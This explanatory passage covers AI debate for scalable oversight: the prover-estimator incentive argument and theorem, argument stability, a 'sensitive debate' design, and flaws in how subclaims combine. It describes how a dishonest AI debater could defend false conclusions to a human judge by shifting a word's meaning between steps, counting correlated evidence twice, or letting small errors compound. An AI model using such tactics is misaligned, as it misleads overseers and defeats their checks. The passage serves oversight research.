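Suppose a prover defends a false conclusion with four subclaims, all of which the conclusion needs. One is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 3/4, and says that exactly one subclaim is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. If the prover then picks a subclaim and says that 3/4 is too low, the human judge will find it true three times in four, for a gain of 1/4, and false once in four, for a loss of 3/4. The average gain is

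(3/4 × 1/4) − (1/4 × 3/4) = 0

An estimator that unfairly doubts a true conclusion scores worse. If it rates the subclaims fairly, it loses points because those ratings are inconsistent with its rating of the conclusion. If it also doubts the subclaims, it loses points when the human judge finds the chosen subclaim true.

Under the main theorem, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, gets an average reward of at least some amount R, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator with only moderately more computing power that keeps the prover's average reward close to R times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability, which had made an earlier version of the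 theorem wrong.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so nobody could carry out that construction in practice. The estimator also has to consider every combination of subclaims, and the bound on the computation it needs grows by a factor of at least eight with each extra subclaim per round.

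Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not produce strategies that models can learn, but they don't regard the result as a refutation. The models were weak, the debates were shallow, and they didn't test deliberately hidden faults. They also trained the estimator on a stronger AI's verdicts on the subclaims, whereas the original design settles only the last claim.

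### Arguments with room for error

Stability measures how much small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can affect the conclusion's probability. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. An argument with a low ρ can tolerate some error.

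A conclusion that needs all 200 steps has a ρ of 200. An estimator can assign each step only a 0.005 probability of being wrong and still be certain that the conclusion is false, if it assumes that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This is the same sum as before, 200 × 0.005 = 1.

An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose a prover claims that most of 99 published studies correctly support a drug. If the prover cites 66 studies and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so even random checks are likely to find one. If the prover cites only 50, a single bad study is enough to overturn the majority.

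| Studies said to support the drug | Fewest errors that overturn the majority | Chance that 10 random checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 96% | 10 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 20% | 48 |

The value of ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the overseer sets a low limit on ρ, close votes therefore fail the stability requirement, as do long derivations and timelines in which every event must have happened as described. Some of these arguments are correct, but an honest prover may still lose with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can't tell a sound fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Rejecting both makes the method less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false conclusions.

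*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler design for the same class of arguments. The prover lists subclaims and says which are true. The opponent wins at once if it can show that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, so it doesn't need to know which one is false. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judge settles the last subclaim reached.

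With d levels and a limit of ρ at each, one run catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels, with 99 subclaims at each and a ρ of 4, that probability is at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times gives at least a 95% chance of catching the error and takes 191 human judgements. Checking every bottom-level subclaim would take 99³, or 970,299. This guarantee applies to each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

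Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better on such arguments if it can ask people for verdicts but can't examine how they reach them. So when a conclusion needs all 200 steps, no set of debate rules can avoid most of the checking. The prover has to find a more stable argument, or the overseer needs other information about where the fault is likely to be.

### Flaws in how the steps combine

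Both designs assume that the debaters have the right rule for combining subclaims, so that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct conclusion. In ordinary-language arguments, the mistake is often in how the subclaims are combined. An overseer who checks all 200 steps separately could then approve every one and miss the mistake.

A word can change its meaning between steps. Suppose step 40 of an argument is "90% of patients recovered within a month", where "recovered" means "left hospital". Step 150 is "recovered patients can safely do heavy work", where "recovered" means "have no symptoms". Both statements may be true, but it doesn't follow that 90% of patients can safely do heavy work after a month. Someone checking either step alone will naturally use the meaning that makes it true.

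Barnes and Christiano encountered this tactic in their debates and proposed a remedy called cross-examination. The overseer saves a copy of the AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. A copy saved at step 40 doesn't know which definition would help at step 150, so it can't tailor its answer. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point.

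A report can also count the same evidence twice, for example by citing a trial and news articles about that trial as separate support. This is especially dangerous for stable arguments, which rely on many pieces of evidence for their safety. Suppose five pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of the five will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. If all five are right or wrong together because they depend on the same survey, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time.

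Checking the pieces separately reveals a 10% error rate in either case. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author had not had an expert check it, analyzes this kind of failure and points out that adding more evidence from the same source doesn't reduce the risk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that the human verdicts can't establish independence, so someone has to find out where the evidence came from.

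Small approximations can compound when they all err in the same direction. If each of 200 steps in a cost estimate rounds the running total up by 1%, the final figure is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, times the correct one. A checker who allows a 1% error in each step will pass every step. Recalculating the total from the original figures without rounding would expose the problem.

An argument can also imply more than its true claims support. To let the honest debater challenge this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which debater's conclusion is better, given all the subclaims and answers. The debaters can then dispute the step from the evidence to the conclusion as a claim in its own right. The judge still has to understand how the claims fit together, which may be as hard as judging the original argument.
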